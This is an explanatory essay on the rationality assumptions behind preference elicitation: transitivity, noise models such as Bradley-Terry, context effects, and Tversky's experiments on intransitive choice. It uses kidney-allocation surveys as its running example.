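# Unrealistic assumptions in preference elicitation: rationality, stable and acyclic preferences, and truthful respondents

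## What an elicitation study asks, and what it assumes about the answers

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value by asking them a limited number of questions. Market researchers use it to study consumers, health researchers use it to fit care to patients' wishes, and software designers use it to build recommender systems. In the past decade, computer scientists have also applied it to moral questions, such as which patient should receive a scarce organ, or what a self-driving car should do when every option will hurt someone. In the usual design, a respondent sees two options at a time and picks one. The researcher uses a few dozen of these choices to work out a general rule, which can then predict the respondent's choice between options they weren't asked about.

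Inferring the rule from the picks means assuming, roughly, that the respondent has settled preferences, that they are orderly enough for numbers to represent them, and that she reports them in her answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) accept that such assumptions can be appropriate in some domains, but argue that research in moral psychology casts doubt on them for moral judgments. Their example is a question from a survey on kidney allocation, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). The respondent must choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life.

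### From features to a recommendation

The researcher first decides which options respondents will compare. These options are called *alternatives*, and each is a bundle of features such as age or years on the waiting list. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, left part of this decision to the public. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Age came first (80 people for, 10 against), then health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), then general health (44 to 9). The researchers kept those three and dropped the rest, including whether the patient has dependents (18 to 5). They acknowledge that their instructions mentioned age as an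 example, which probably pushed people towards it.

They then reduced each attribute to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients. A respondent who cares about dependents, or who thinks 50 is quite different from 70, cannot express that in this survey. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), drawing on a point by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, warns that if the alternatives are badly represented, no later step can recover participants' true judgments.

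In a *pairwise comparison*, the respondent says which of two alternatives they prefer. Eight patients make 28 pairs, few enough that Freedman and colleagues could put every pair to each of 289 new participants, for 8,092 answers in all. But four features with ten values each make 10,000 possible patients and nearly 50 million pairs, so a larger study has to infer most of a respondent's preferences from the fitted rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that poses dilemmas about self-driving cars. That is about 14 answers per person, while the number of situations a car might meet is infinite.

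The researcher then fits *utilities*, numbers assigned to the alternatives so that preferred alternatives get higher ones, and uses them to predict or recommend. Studies vary a lot in how they use them. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) elicited preferences over policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, using data from the United Kingdom, to find the policy a person would most favour. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a system that could choose for a self-driving car in an emergency when every technical solution had failed and no law settled the choice.

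Freedman and colleagues used their survey scores more modestly. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. The scores only broke ties between sets that yielded the same number of transplants. Even so, in simulations of five years of matching, patients with the highest-scoring profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring one, whereas the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients with each profile. The researchers call this a proof of concept and do not recommend their weights for real use.

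### Complete, transitive and acyclic preferences

Utilities can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences have a certain structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* gives the standard definitions, which start from the relation "at least as good as".

- Preferences are *complete* if, for any two alternatives, the respondent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
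- They are *transitive* if whoever ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, also ranks a at least as high as c.
- They are *acyclic* if no chain of strict preferences leads back to the alternative it started from.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because indifference is itself a judgment that two alternatives are equally good. Someone who cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend may have no ranking of these outcomes at all, which is different from judging them equally bad.

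Transitivity implies acyclicity, but preferences can be acyclic without being transitive. For example, a respondent might prefer a to b and b to c, but be indifferent between a and c. Her preferences are acyclic because no chain of strict preferences returns to its start. But she ranks b at least as high as c, and c at least as high as a, so transitivity would require her to rank b at least as high as a, and she strictly prefers a to b.

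This pattern need not be a sign of confusion. The encyclopedia gives the well-known example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A respondent who is indifferent to a one-day difference in waiting time, but not to a three-year difference, has the same kind of preferences about patients. Such preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle of strict preference.

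Acyclicity is enough for choosing, because it guarantees that every finite set of alternatives contains an *undominated* one, meaning one to which the respondent strictly prefers nothing else in the set. If a finite set had no undominated alternative, we could start anywhere in it, move to something she prefers, then to something she prefers to that, and continue forever. Because the set is finite, we would eventually return to an alternative we had already visited, and the steps in between would form a cycle. Conversely, if her preferences contain a cycle, the alternatives in that cycle form a set with no undominated member. For example, a respondent who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a gives a hospital no guidance on which of the three patients to treat.

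Representing preferences with utilities requires stronger assumptions. For a finite set of alternatives, there is a function u such that a is at least as good as b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b) if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. These conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. To show that they are sufficient, let u(a) be the number of alternatives that a is at least as good as, counting a itself. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity a is also at least as good as everything b is at least as good as, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a is strictly better than b, then u(a) is larger because a is counted in u(a) but not in u(b).

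The respondent with acyclic but intransitive preferences has no such function, because it would have to satisfy both u(a) > u(b) > u(c) and u(a) = u(c). A researcher could still score her alternatives 3, 2 and 1, which respects all her strict preferences, but a and c would then differ by two points even though she is indifferent between them. A study that fits utilities therefore assumes full transitivity, even when acyclicity would be enough for the decision.

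### From utilities to answers

Researchers describe a respondent's preferences with a utility function u but observe only answers, so they need a rule that connects the two. Under the simplest rule, the respondent chooses a over b exactly when u(a) exceeds u(b).

Suppose a respondent cares about two features of a kidney patient. Each year of life gained adds 0.1 to a patient's score, and each year spent waiting adds 0.2. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited 3, while patient B would gain 10 and has waited 7.

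u(A) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6

u(B) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4

By the simple rule she picks A, and would pick A every time.

The researcher does not know the weights and has to infer them from the respondent's answers. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life and B has waited 4 years longer, so choosing A means that ten years of life outweigh four years of waiting. A year of waiting must then count for less than 2.5 times as much as a year of life. If the respondent next prefers a patient who has waited six years longer to one who would gain ten more years, a year of waiting must count for more than about 1.7 times as much. These two answers place the ratio between about 1.7 and 2.5 (the true value is 2), and further questions can narrow the range. But this inference assumes that she makes no mistakes. If she picks B by mistake on the first question, the range excludes the true ratio,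 and a later answer may leave no weights that fit all her answers.

Many researchers therefore let the answer vary. Under the *Bradley-Terry model* the chance of choosing a over b is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

For the two patients, the difference in utility is 0.2, so the probability that the respondent chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55. Although she values A more, under the model she chooses B about 45% of the time. The probability of choosing A is one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as A's advantage grows. The randomness represents whatever makes her answers depart from her utilities.

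Under Bradley-Terry, the size of the weights reflects how reliably the respondent chooses, as well as what she prefers. Multiplying both weights by ten would widen the gap to 2. This would change no answer under the simple rule, but it would raise A's chance to 0.88 under Bradley-Terry.

Freedman and colleagues wrote the same model differently, giving each profile a positive score p and setting the chance of choosing i over j to p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The two forms are equivalent when p equals e to the power u. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy got a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, which implies that respondents would choose the first patient over the second about 81 per cent of the time.

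If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues think this is the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry, so they reran their simulation with weights that kept the order of the profiles but shrank the steps between them to 0.001. The matchings hardly changed. This answers the objection for a system that only breaks ties, but not for one that has to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. The researchers decline to use their scores for that purpose.

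### What the researcher takes for granted

A study that runs through all these steps and treats the result as what people value relies on most of the following assumptions.

- The respondent chooses the alternative with the higher utility, apart from random error.
- Her preferences are complete and transitive, and so contain no cycles.
- They stay the same during the survey and until someone acts on the result.
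- They do not depend on the wording or order of the questions, or on the circumstances in which she answers.
- The fitted formula, with its chosen features and fixed weights, can describe how she decides.
- She knows her preferences and reports them truthfully.
- Where respondents disagree, a single set of numbers can represent them all.

Keswani and colleagues name three assumptions that are common when a program picks the questions: stable preferences that do not depend on the sequence of questions, a suitable class of models, and limited noise. Other assumptions are harder to find in a methods section because they are built into the study's design.

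In the kidney study, Freedman and colleagues gave each profile its own score, so their main analysis did not have to assume that age, drinking and cancer combine by fixed weights. It did assume that one order fits everybody, because they pooled the answers of all 289 people before fitting. After pooling, a participant who always favours the non-drinker and another who always favours the patient without cancer look the same as two participants who cannot make up their minds. The researchers place their approach in a tradition that reads votes as noisy evidence of an "underlying truth", which is a strong assumption to make about who deserves a kidney. Each participant saw each pair once, so we cannot tell from the data whether anyone would have answered differently a second time. The choices were hypothetical and participants received a flat dollar, so they had no obvious reason to lie but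 also little reason to think hard.

Noothigattu and colleagues fit a separate model for each voter before merging the models, which keeps disagreement between voters separate from error until the merge. But they assume more about each individual. They use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that treats each alternative's utility as a random draw from a bell curve centred on a weighted sum of the alternative's features. Each set of draws produces a complete and transitive ranking, and adding a third alternative never changes the odds between the first two. They describe these as simple choices to illustrate a framework that could accommodate more complex ones. The assumption that preferences are stable is harder to relax, because answers given once on a website are meant to determine what a car does years later.

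Lee, Psomas, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) go further in the same direction with WeBuildAI, a framework in which the people an algorithm affects each build a model of their own views, and the models then vote on their behalf, so people don't have to share one set of weights. But a person is absent when her model votes, so the vote represents her view only if she still holds the view she put into the model and the model extends it correctly to cases she never considered. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) proposes ten axes for evaluating whether such arrangements amount to real participation.

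The assumption about circumstances is easy to miss because a survey answer looks so much like a preference. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, gives the example of two academics who review papers. One writes 800 words per review and the other 400. A system that learns from their behaviour might infer that the first is twice as thorough, when in fact the second is a postdoc with a 60-hour week who writes at midnight. The chapter also criticises the Bradley-Terry model for leaving out tiredness and workload. A similar problem arises in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, where participants took between 1.5 and 38.5 minutes to answer the same 28 questions, and the fit gives all their answers equal weight.

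The most demanding assumptions about the respondent come from *active learning*, a branch of machine learning for situations in which data are plentiful but labels are scarce. The program picks the example whose label would most improve its model, requests that label, updates the model and picks again. The labels come from an *oracle*, which is assumed to answer every question correctly. This assumption is reasonable enough when the question is whether a photograph shows a cat, because the labeller can look up or check the answer. Keswani and colleagues describe how elicitation researchers adopted this set-up, with the respondent as the oracle and her choice between two patients as the label. Her choice can be checked only against her other answers. Methods that allow for noise soften the assumption, but they still use her earlier answers to choose the next question.

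## Reading utilities from imperfect choices

A study that allows for mistakes still assumes that the respondent's underlying preferences are rational, that her mistakes favour neither option, and that they are most frequent when the two utilities are close. The kidney survey provides some evidence for the last assumption, since Keswani and colleagues report that answers to a repeated question varied more when participants found the question difficult. But a question can also be difficult because the stakes on each side are large, and then the gap between the two utilities is a poor guide to how often people will change their answers.

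### Where the logistic rule comes from

A *random utility model* adds random noise to each alternative's utility and assumes that the respondent picks the alternative with the higher total. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) names two common noise distributions, the Gaussian (Thurstone, 1927) and the Gumbel (Luce, 1959), which has a longer tail on the high side. Gumbel noise leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

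Write g for the true gap u(a) − u(b), and suppose the noise on each alternative is an independent Gumbel draw. The chance that such a draw falls below x is F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), and its density is f(x) = e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). The respondent picks a whenever the noise on b is smaller than the noise on a plus g. If the noise on a happens to equal x, this has probability F(x + g). Averaging over all values of x gives

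P(a over b) = ∫ f(x) F(x + g) dx = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−g))) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−g))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), the logistic rule.

A Gumbel draw has a mean of about 0.58 rather than zero, but this mean is added to the utility of both alternatives, so it cancels when they are compared. Gaussian noise gives an S-shaped curve that is hard to distinguish from the logistic curve in a survey of ordinary size. The assumption that the two draws are independent of each other and of the displayed features matters much more.

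### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

Randomness can enter at two points. Under *response noise*, the respondent compares two patients by fixed utilities and the error comes afterwards. Under *preference noise*, the utilities themselves vary from one question to the next, perhaps because waiting time seems more important to her at one moment than at another. Keswani and colleagues, who simulate both kinds, write them for a respondent whose utility is a weighted sum of features. With w for her list of weights and w·a for the weighted sum of a's features, the rules are:

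Response noise: choose a if w·a − w·b + ε > 0, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Preference noise: choose a if w·a − w·b > 0, where w ~ N(w\*, σ²I/n), drawn afresh for each question

Here N is a Gaussian distribution, w\* is her average weights, and n is the number of features. The term σ²I/n means that each weight varies independently with variance σ²/n.

The two rules imply different patterns of error. Under response noise, the chance of choosing a is Φ(g/σ), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve and g is the utility gap, so only the gap matters. Under preference noise, the gap is divided by the standard deviation of one weight times the distance between the two patients' lists of features. For the same utility gap, errors are therefore more likely when the patients' features differ more.

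The respondent from the previous section gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.2 to each year of waiting. In this example, σ is 1 under response noise, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 under preference noise. The last two columns give her chance of choosing patient A.

| A's advantage | B's advantage | Utility gap | Response noise | Preference noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
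| 10 more years of life | 4 more years waiting | 0.2 | 58% | 64% |
| 20 more years of life | 8 more years waiting | 0.4 | 66% | 64% |
| 1 more year of life | none | 0.1 | 54% | 98% |

Doubling every difference makes her choices more reliable under response noise but doesn't change them under preference noise. When A's only advantage is one extra year of life, the gap is the smallest in the table, so her choice under response noise is close to a coin toss. Under preference noise she picks A almost every time, because her weight on a year of life hardly ever drops below zero. The preference-noise prediction seems more plausible when one patient is better in one respect and equal in all others.

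If preference noise is the correct account, a researcher who fits Bradley-Terry will misread such easy questions. Under that model, a 98 per cent choice implies a utility gap of about 3.8, so one year of life would appear to be worth 3.8 points, and ten years 38. Yet when those ten years are weighed against four years of waiting, the 64 per cent result implies a gap of only about 0.6. Fitting both questions requires a compromise that depends on how many questions of each type the survey contained.

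### What choices reveal about the size of a utility

Researchers often add a *sensitivity* to the logistic rule, a positive number β that says how closely the respondent's choices follow her utilities:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

At β = 1, the earlier utility difference of 0.2 again gives a 0.55 probability of choosing a. A respondent with the same utilities but five times the sensitivity chooses a with probability 0.73, as does one whose sensitivity is 1 and whose utilities differ by 1.0. The formula contains only the product of β and the utility difference, so no number of answers can reveal whether a respondent cares five times as much or answers five times as carefully. Adding a constant to all her utilities also leaves her choice probabilities unchanged. The glossary of Stanford's textbook describes this as identification "only up to location/scale transformations",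 and researchers handle it by convention, usually by fixing β at 1.

The convention is harmless for some purposes, such as estimating the respondent's rate of exchange between waiting and years of life. That rate is a ratio of two weights, so β cancels. But the convention distorts comparisons of the sizes of fitted utilities across people. If a hospital adds up the utilities of all its respondents, those who answered attentively get more influence than those who were tired, regardless of what either group cares about.

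Even the ratio is reliable only if sensitivity stays constant within the survey. Suppose a respondent reads the row on years of life carefully (β = 5) and skims the row on waiting time (β = 1). If the better option on each row is worth 0.2 more to her, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time on the first row and 55 per cent on the second. A researcher who fixed β at 1 throughout would conclude that the difference in years of life matters five times as much to her as the difference in waiting time, although the two matter equally.

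### Choices that depend on the other alternatives

With more than two alternatives, the same independent Gumbel noise makes the probability of choosing each one proportional to e^(βu). The ratio between the probabilities of a and b is then e^(β(u(a) − u(b))), so adding or removing other alternatives does not change it. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The standard counterexample concerns a commuter who takes a car or a red bus with equal probability. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. All three options have equal utility, so the formula gives each a probability of one third and predicts that car use will fall from a half to a third. A sensible forecast keeps the car at a half and gives each bus a quarter, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. The formula fails because the model assumes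 that random changes in the appeal of each bus are independent, when whatever makes the commuter favour the red bus on a given morning also makes her favour the blue one.

The same thing happens when the randomness comes from pooling different people. If half the public always drives and half always takes a bus, the pooled shares violate independence with respect to car and bus even though no individual does. According to Stanford's textbook, the assumption can therefore be expected to fail wherever preferences differ between users or contexts.

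The same problem arises in a kidney survey that shows two patients at a time, because Bradley-Terry links the choice probabilities across pairs. Utility gaps add up, so odds multiply. Suppose respondents split evenly between a young patient and an older one who has waited longer. Suppose also that a third patient is identical to the older one but has waited one month more, and that nine respondents in ten choose him over the older one. The odds of 1:1 and 9:1 multiply to 9:1, so the model predicts that the extra month would also lead nine in ten to choose him over the young patient.

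A random utility model can handle the bus example if similar alternatives share noise. In any random utility model whose noise does not depend on what else is on offer, an alternative that has the highest utility among three also has the highest utility in any pair that includes it. Adding an alternative can therefore never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. This weaker property is called *regularity*, and shared noise cannot account for choices that violate it.

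Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to violate it. For each of several categories, they gave people a choice between a target and a competitor, each better in one respect. They then added a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor, so almost nobody had a reason to choose it. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, adding the decoy made people more likely to choose the target in every category except lottery tickets. This *attraction effect* also contradicts the usual expectation, illustrated by the bus example, that a new alternative takes most of its share from the one it resembles.

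*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent choose London. If adding a trip to London without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40 per cent, no fixed set of utilities with fixed noise can explain the change. Researchers have also found other context effects, including the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular because a new one makes it the middle of the range.

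Researchers dispute how much the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. Later consumer experiments found it when they described products only by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. It typically disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when a photograph conveyed the quality of a hotel room. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on stylised descriptions that invite people to compare options number by number, and doubted its practical significance. This is less reassuring for surveys than for shops, because surveys can use such descriptions. The kidney question, for example, presents its patients as two columns of numbers, the format that produced the effect. It shows only two patients, so it has no decoy, but a survey that asked respondents to choose among three patients in the same format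 would have reason to check for the effect.

### Separating what people want from how they err

The attraction effect, if it is an error at all, is a systematic one, so it will appear as a preference in a model that assumes mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of data is enough to learn both the errors and the preferences without further assumptions.

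One model describes a person by two unknowns: a *reward function* R, which records what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even if he knew how she would behave in every situation, he could not rule out any reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs her actual behaviour is compatible with all of them.

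A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward, and find that it favours the wrong pairs. Three absurd ones are about as short as any pair can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and is perfectly rational.
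- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

A realistic account has to specify how strongly each bias works, on whom and when, which takes a longer program. The argument for this last point rests on plausibility rather than proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages considered reasonable.

The realistic account also has an opposite that is almost as short. For any planner p and reward R that fit the behaviour, we can define a reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R. In the kidney survey, one reading is that the respondent wants the kidney to go to patients who would gain many years and have waited long, and usually picks accordingly. The reversed reading is that she wants it to go to those who would gain least and have waited least, and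 usually picks the patient she wants less. In the logistic formula, the reversal changes the signs of both β and u, which leaves their product unchanged. Her answers therefore don't determine even the direction of her utilities. Researchers settle the direction by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that seems so natural that they rarely state it.

The theorem matters in practice because milder versions of the same ambiguity are common, even though nobody designing a survey takes the reversed reading seriously. A respondent who always favours the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old may think that the young have a stronger claim, or may think only years of life matter and overestimate how many more the younger patient would gain. Her answers are the same either way, but a hospital that knew the real survival figures ought to act differently in the two cases.

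Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They cannot be inferred from any amount of observed behaviour. Researchers have tried to add them in several ways.

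One way to infer utilities from imperfect choices is to observe people in tasks where their goal is already known, learn how they err there, and apply the result to tasks where their goal is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an early attempt. The method works if people err in the same way in both settings. It faces a more basic obstacle with moral questions, because a task with a known goal needs an answer that everyone accepts as correct. The contested kidney cases are interesting because they have no such answer.

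Another approach is to restrict the errors. In a second version of the early attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a biased agent's behaviour. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, make a much weaker assumption, that whoever strictly prefers one alternative picks it more than half the time. The error rate may differ from pair to pair, and the researcher need not know it. Their estimator finds the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices, and under some technical conditions it converges on the true one as randomly drawn questions accumulate. It does not require preferences to be transitive.

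Both noise rules in the table above satisfy the method's assumption, so a researcher who only wants the order of the alternatives does not have to choose between them. The reversed reading violates it, because a respondent who picks what she wants less is wrong more than half the time. The method recovers the order of the alternatives but not how strongly the respondent prefers one to another. Its guarantee applies to large samples, but a typical respondent gives only a few dozen answers.

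The method also requires that wherever a is at least as good as b, there are alternatives very close to the two for which the preference is strict. Without such a condition, complete indifference would explain any behaviour, much as a planner that ignores the reward does. But the condition also excludes a drinker who cannot taste small changes in sugar, because she is indifferent among cups with nearly the same amount. The method also cannot correct a bias that produces the wrong choice most of the time. If the respondent regularly overestimates how long young patients will live, more data will only bring the estimate closer to her mistake.

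The remaining option is to collect evidence besides choices. Keswani and colleagues mention studies that ask people how strongly they prefer an alternative, or why they chose it. A respondent who says she chose the 30-year-old because he would live longer tells the researcher which of the two readings to use, provided her explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's own accounts of their mistakes. They cite a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

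### Models of how people compare alternatives

De Peuter and colleagues use human data to test a specific assumption about error. Their model builds on earlier work by co-author Andrew Howes, a cognitive scientist, and treats people as rational within the limits of their attention and arithmetic. In the model, the respondent has only a noisy estimate of her utility for each alternative. She also roughly compares the alternatives on each feature, judging one to be higher than, lower than or about the same as another, and is sometimes wrong. She combines the estimates with the comparisons and picks the alternative with the highest expected utility.

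This is enough to produce the attraction effect even when preferences are perfectly stable. If London with coffee beats another trip in one respect and ties with it in the rest, that is slight evidence that London with coffee is good, and someone unsure of her own estimate benefits from using it. The exact calculation is too slow for fitting the model, so the researchers train neural networks to approximate it. They also extend the model so that the average features of the displayed alternatives can shift the weights.

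De Peuter and colleagues compare the models on choices between hotels, voting districts, cars and rented properties. On three of the four data sets, the extended version predicts unseen choices significantly better than Bradley-Terry and two of its variants, though it lowers their measure of prediction error by only about 4 to 6 per cent relative to Bradley-Terry. On the cars, the Linear Context Logit, an existing variant that learns context effects from the data, does better. The researchers suspect they had too few sets of cars to train their networks on.

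For preference elicitation, the voting districts are the most informative case. Participants had seen two districts at a time and picked the more compact one, and separate small groups had ranked six larger sets of districts. The researchers fitted each model to the pairwise choices and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the order of its utilities matched the rankings. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

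| Model | Agreement with separate rankings | Prediction error on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.162 | 3432 |
| Linear Context Logit | 0.286 | 3305 |
| Bounded rationality | 0.622 | 3371 |
| Bounded rationality, extended | 0.525 | 3276 |

The Linear Context Logit predicts the choices better than the basic bounded-rationality model, but its utilities agree with the rankings less than half as well. A researcher who selected a model by its predictions alone would have chosen the worse of these two sets of utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity, in which models that fit the answers about equally well imply different preferences. Here it is large enough to affect results, and telling the models apart took evidence from outside the pairwise choices.

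The gain in agreement is large, but it was measured on six sets of districts, and the researchers found it essential to constrain the error parameters while fitting. For their own models, they did this with a prior based on their understanding of how the model works. People also largely share a standard for judging whether a district's shape looks compact. No comparable ranking of kidney patients exists to serve as a check.

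The model also did well with few questions. In a replay of the property data, where a program picked 25 questions for each of 75 participants, both versions predicted the remaining answers better than the other models at every step after the start. The researchers' three design studies, on car frames, water drainage and chemical synthesis, are weaker evidence because their simulated users choose according to the same model that the program then fits.

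## Whether people's preferences run in circles

Any model that gives each alternative a utility has to treat a cycle in the answers as a mistake. That is reasonable if people's underlying preferences never run in circles. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether that is true. Their experiments have mostly used small gambles, which they can vary precisely and pay out with real money.

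### A sensible rule that leads to a cycle

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants differ by more than 3 IQ points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer considers the difference too small to trust and hires the more experienced applicant. Tversky calls this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

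Suppose a respondent judges kidney patients the same way. She cares most about years of life gained, but she ignores differences of five years or less because survival forecasts are rough. In those cases she picks whoever has waited longer.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 6 |
| b | 14 | 4 |
| c | 18 | 2 |

Patients a and b differ by four years of life, which the respondent ignores, so she picks a because he has waited longer. She picks b over c for the same reason. But the two four-year differences add up to eight years between a and c, which she doesn't ignore, so she picks c over a and her preferences form a cycle.

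Preferences can run in circles even without a sharp threshold. Tversky proved that if people compare alternatives with three or more features by adding up the advantages on each feature, their preferences will violate transitivity for some alternatives unless each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size.

### Tversky's experiments

To test for cycles in noisy answers, Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x over y more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes *weak stochastic transitivity*: if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2. He designed five gambles to elicit choices that violate it.

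| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook a difference of 1/24 in that chance and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between gambles a and e and choose the better chance.

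Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who had shown roughly this pattern. In each of five weekly sessions, they chose between all ten pairs of gambles four times, making 20 choices per pair in total. Other gambles were mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85, c over d 80 and d over e 85, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and he judged the violations statistically significant for five of them.

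Tversky's second experiment is closer to a survey about patients. Students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He selected 15 of 36 students, estimated each one's threshold from a first session and built new profiles around it. Their choices then formed cycles in about 31 per cent of the trios of applicants, compared with the 20 per cent he calculated for people with transitive preferences and noisy answers.

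We can learn little from these experiments about how common cycles are, because Tversky chose both the participants and the alternatives to produce them. He says he wasn't testing whether preferences are transitive in general. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 met his selection criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning.

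### Whether a cycle is irrational

Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. The usual argument that they should be is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and currently has c. She should be willing to pay a little for each of three exchanges: c for b, b for a, and a for c. She would then have c again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process until she had no money left.

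Tversky accepts the argument but doubts that his participants were irrational. Comparing complicated alternatives one feature at a time takes less effort than valuing each as a whole, and may lead to fewer errors. The result can be a very good approximation to what a person wants, even if it produces cycles for a few specially constructed alternatives. People who use this shortcut assume that nobody has chosen the alternatives to exploit it. That is usually true, but Tversky did choose them that way in his experiments.

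This is a good defence of the shortcut, but not of cyclic preferences. If the shortcut approximates something else the person wants, the cycle is an error in the approximation, and a researcher is right to look for an orderly preference behind it. The reply is also weaker when the choice affects other people. Even if no trader exploited the respondent, a hospital that followed her cycle by comparing two patients and then the winner with the third would always give the kidney to the patient left out of the first comparison.

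### Cyclic choices from orderly preferences

A person's choices can also form a cycle on average even if her preferences are never cyclic. Suppose a respondent sometimes ranks patients a, b and c by years of life, sometimes by waiting time and sometimes by number of dependents, and that these criteria give the orders abc, bca and cab respectively. If she uses each criterion a third of the time, she chooses a over b two-thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a.

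| Order she holds | a or b? | b or c? | a or c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |
| Majority answer | a, 2/3 of the time | b, 2/3 of the time | c, 2/3 of the time |

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking of the places is transitive on each day, but her choices across the three days violate weak stochastic transitivity.

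Both noise rules from the previous section exclude this pattern. Under either rule, the respondent picks the alternative with the higher average utility more than half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. A researcher who assumes either rule could therefore mistake a change of criterion for a cyclic preference.

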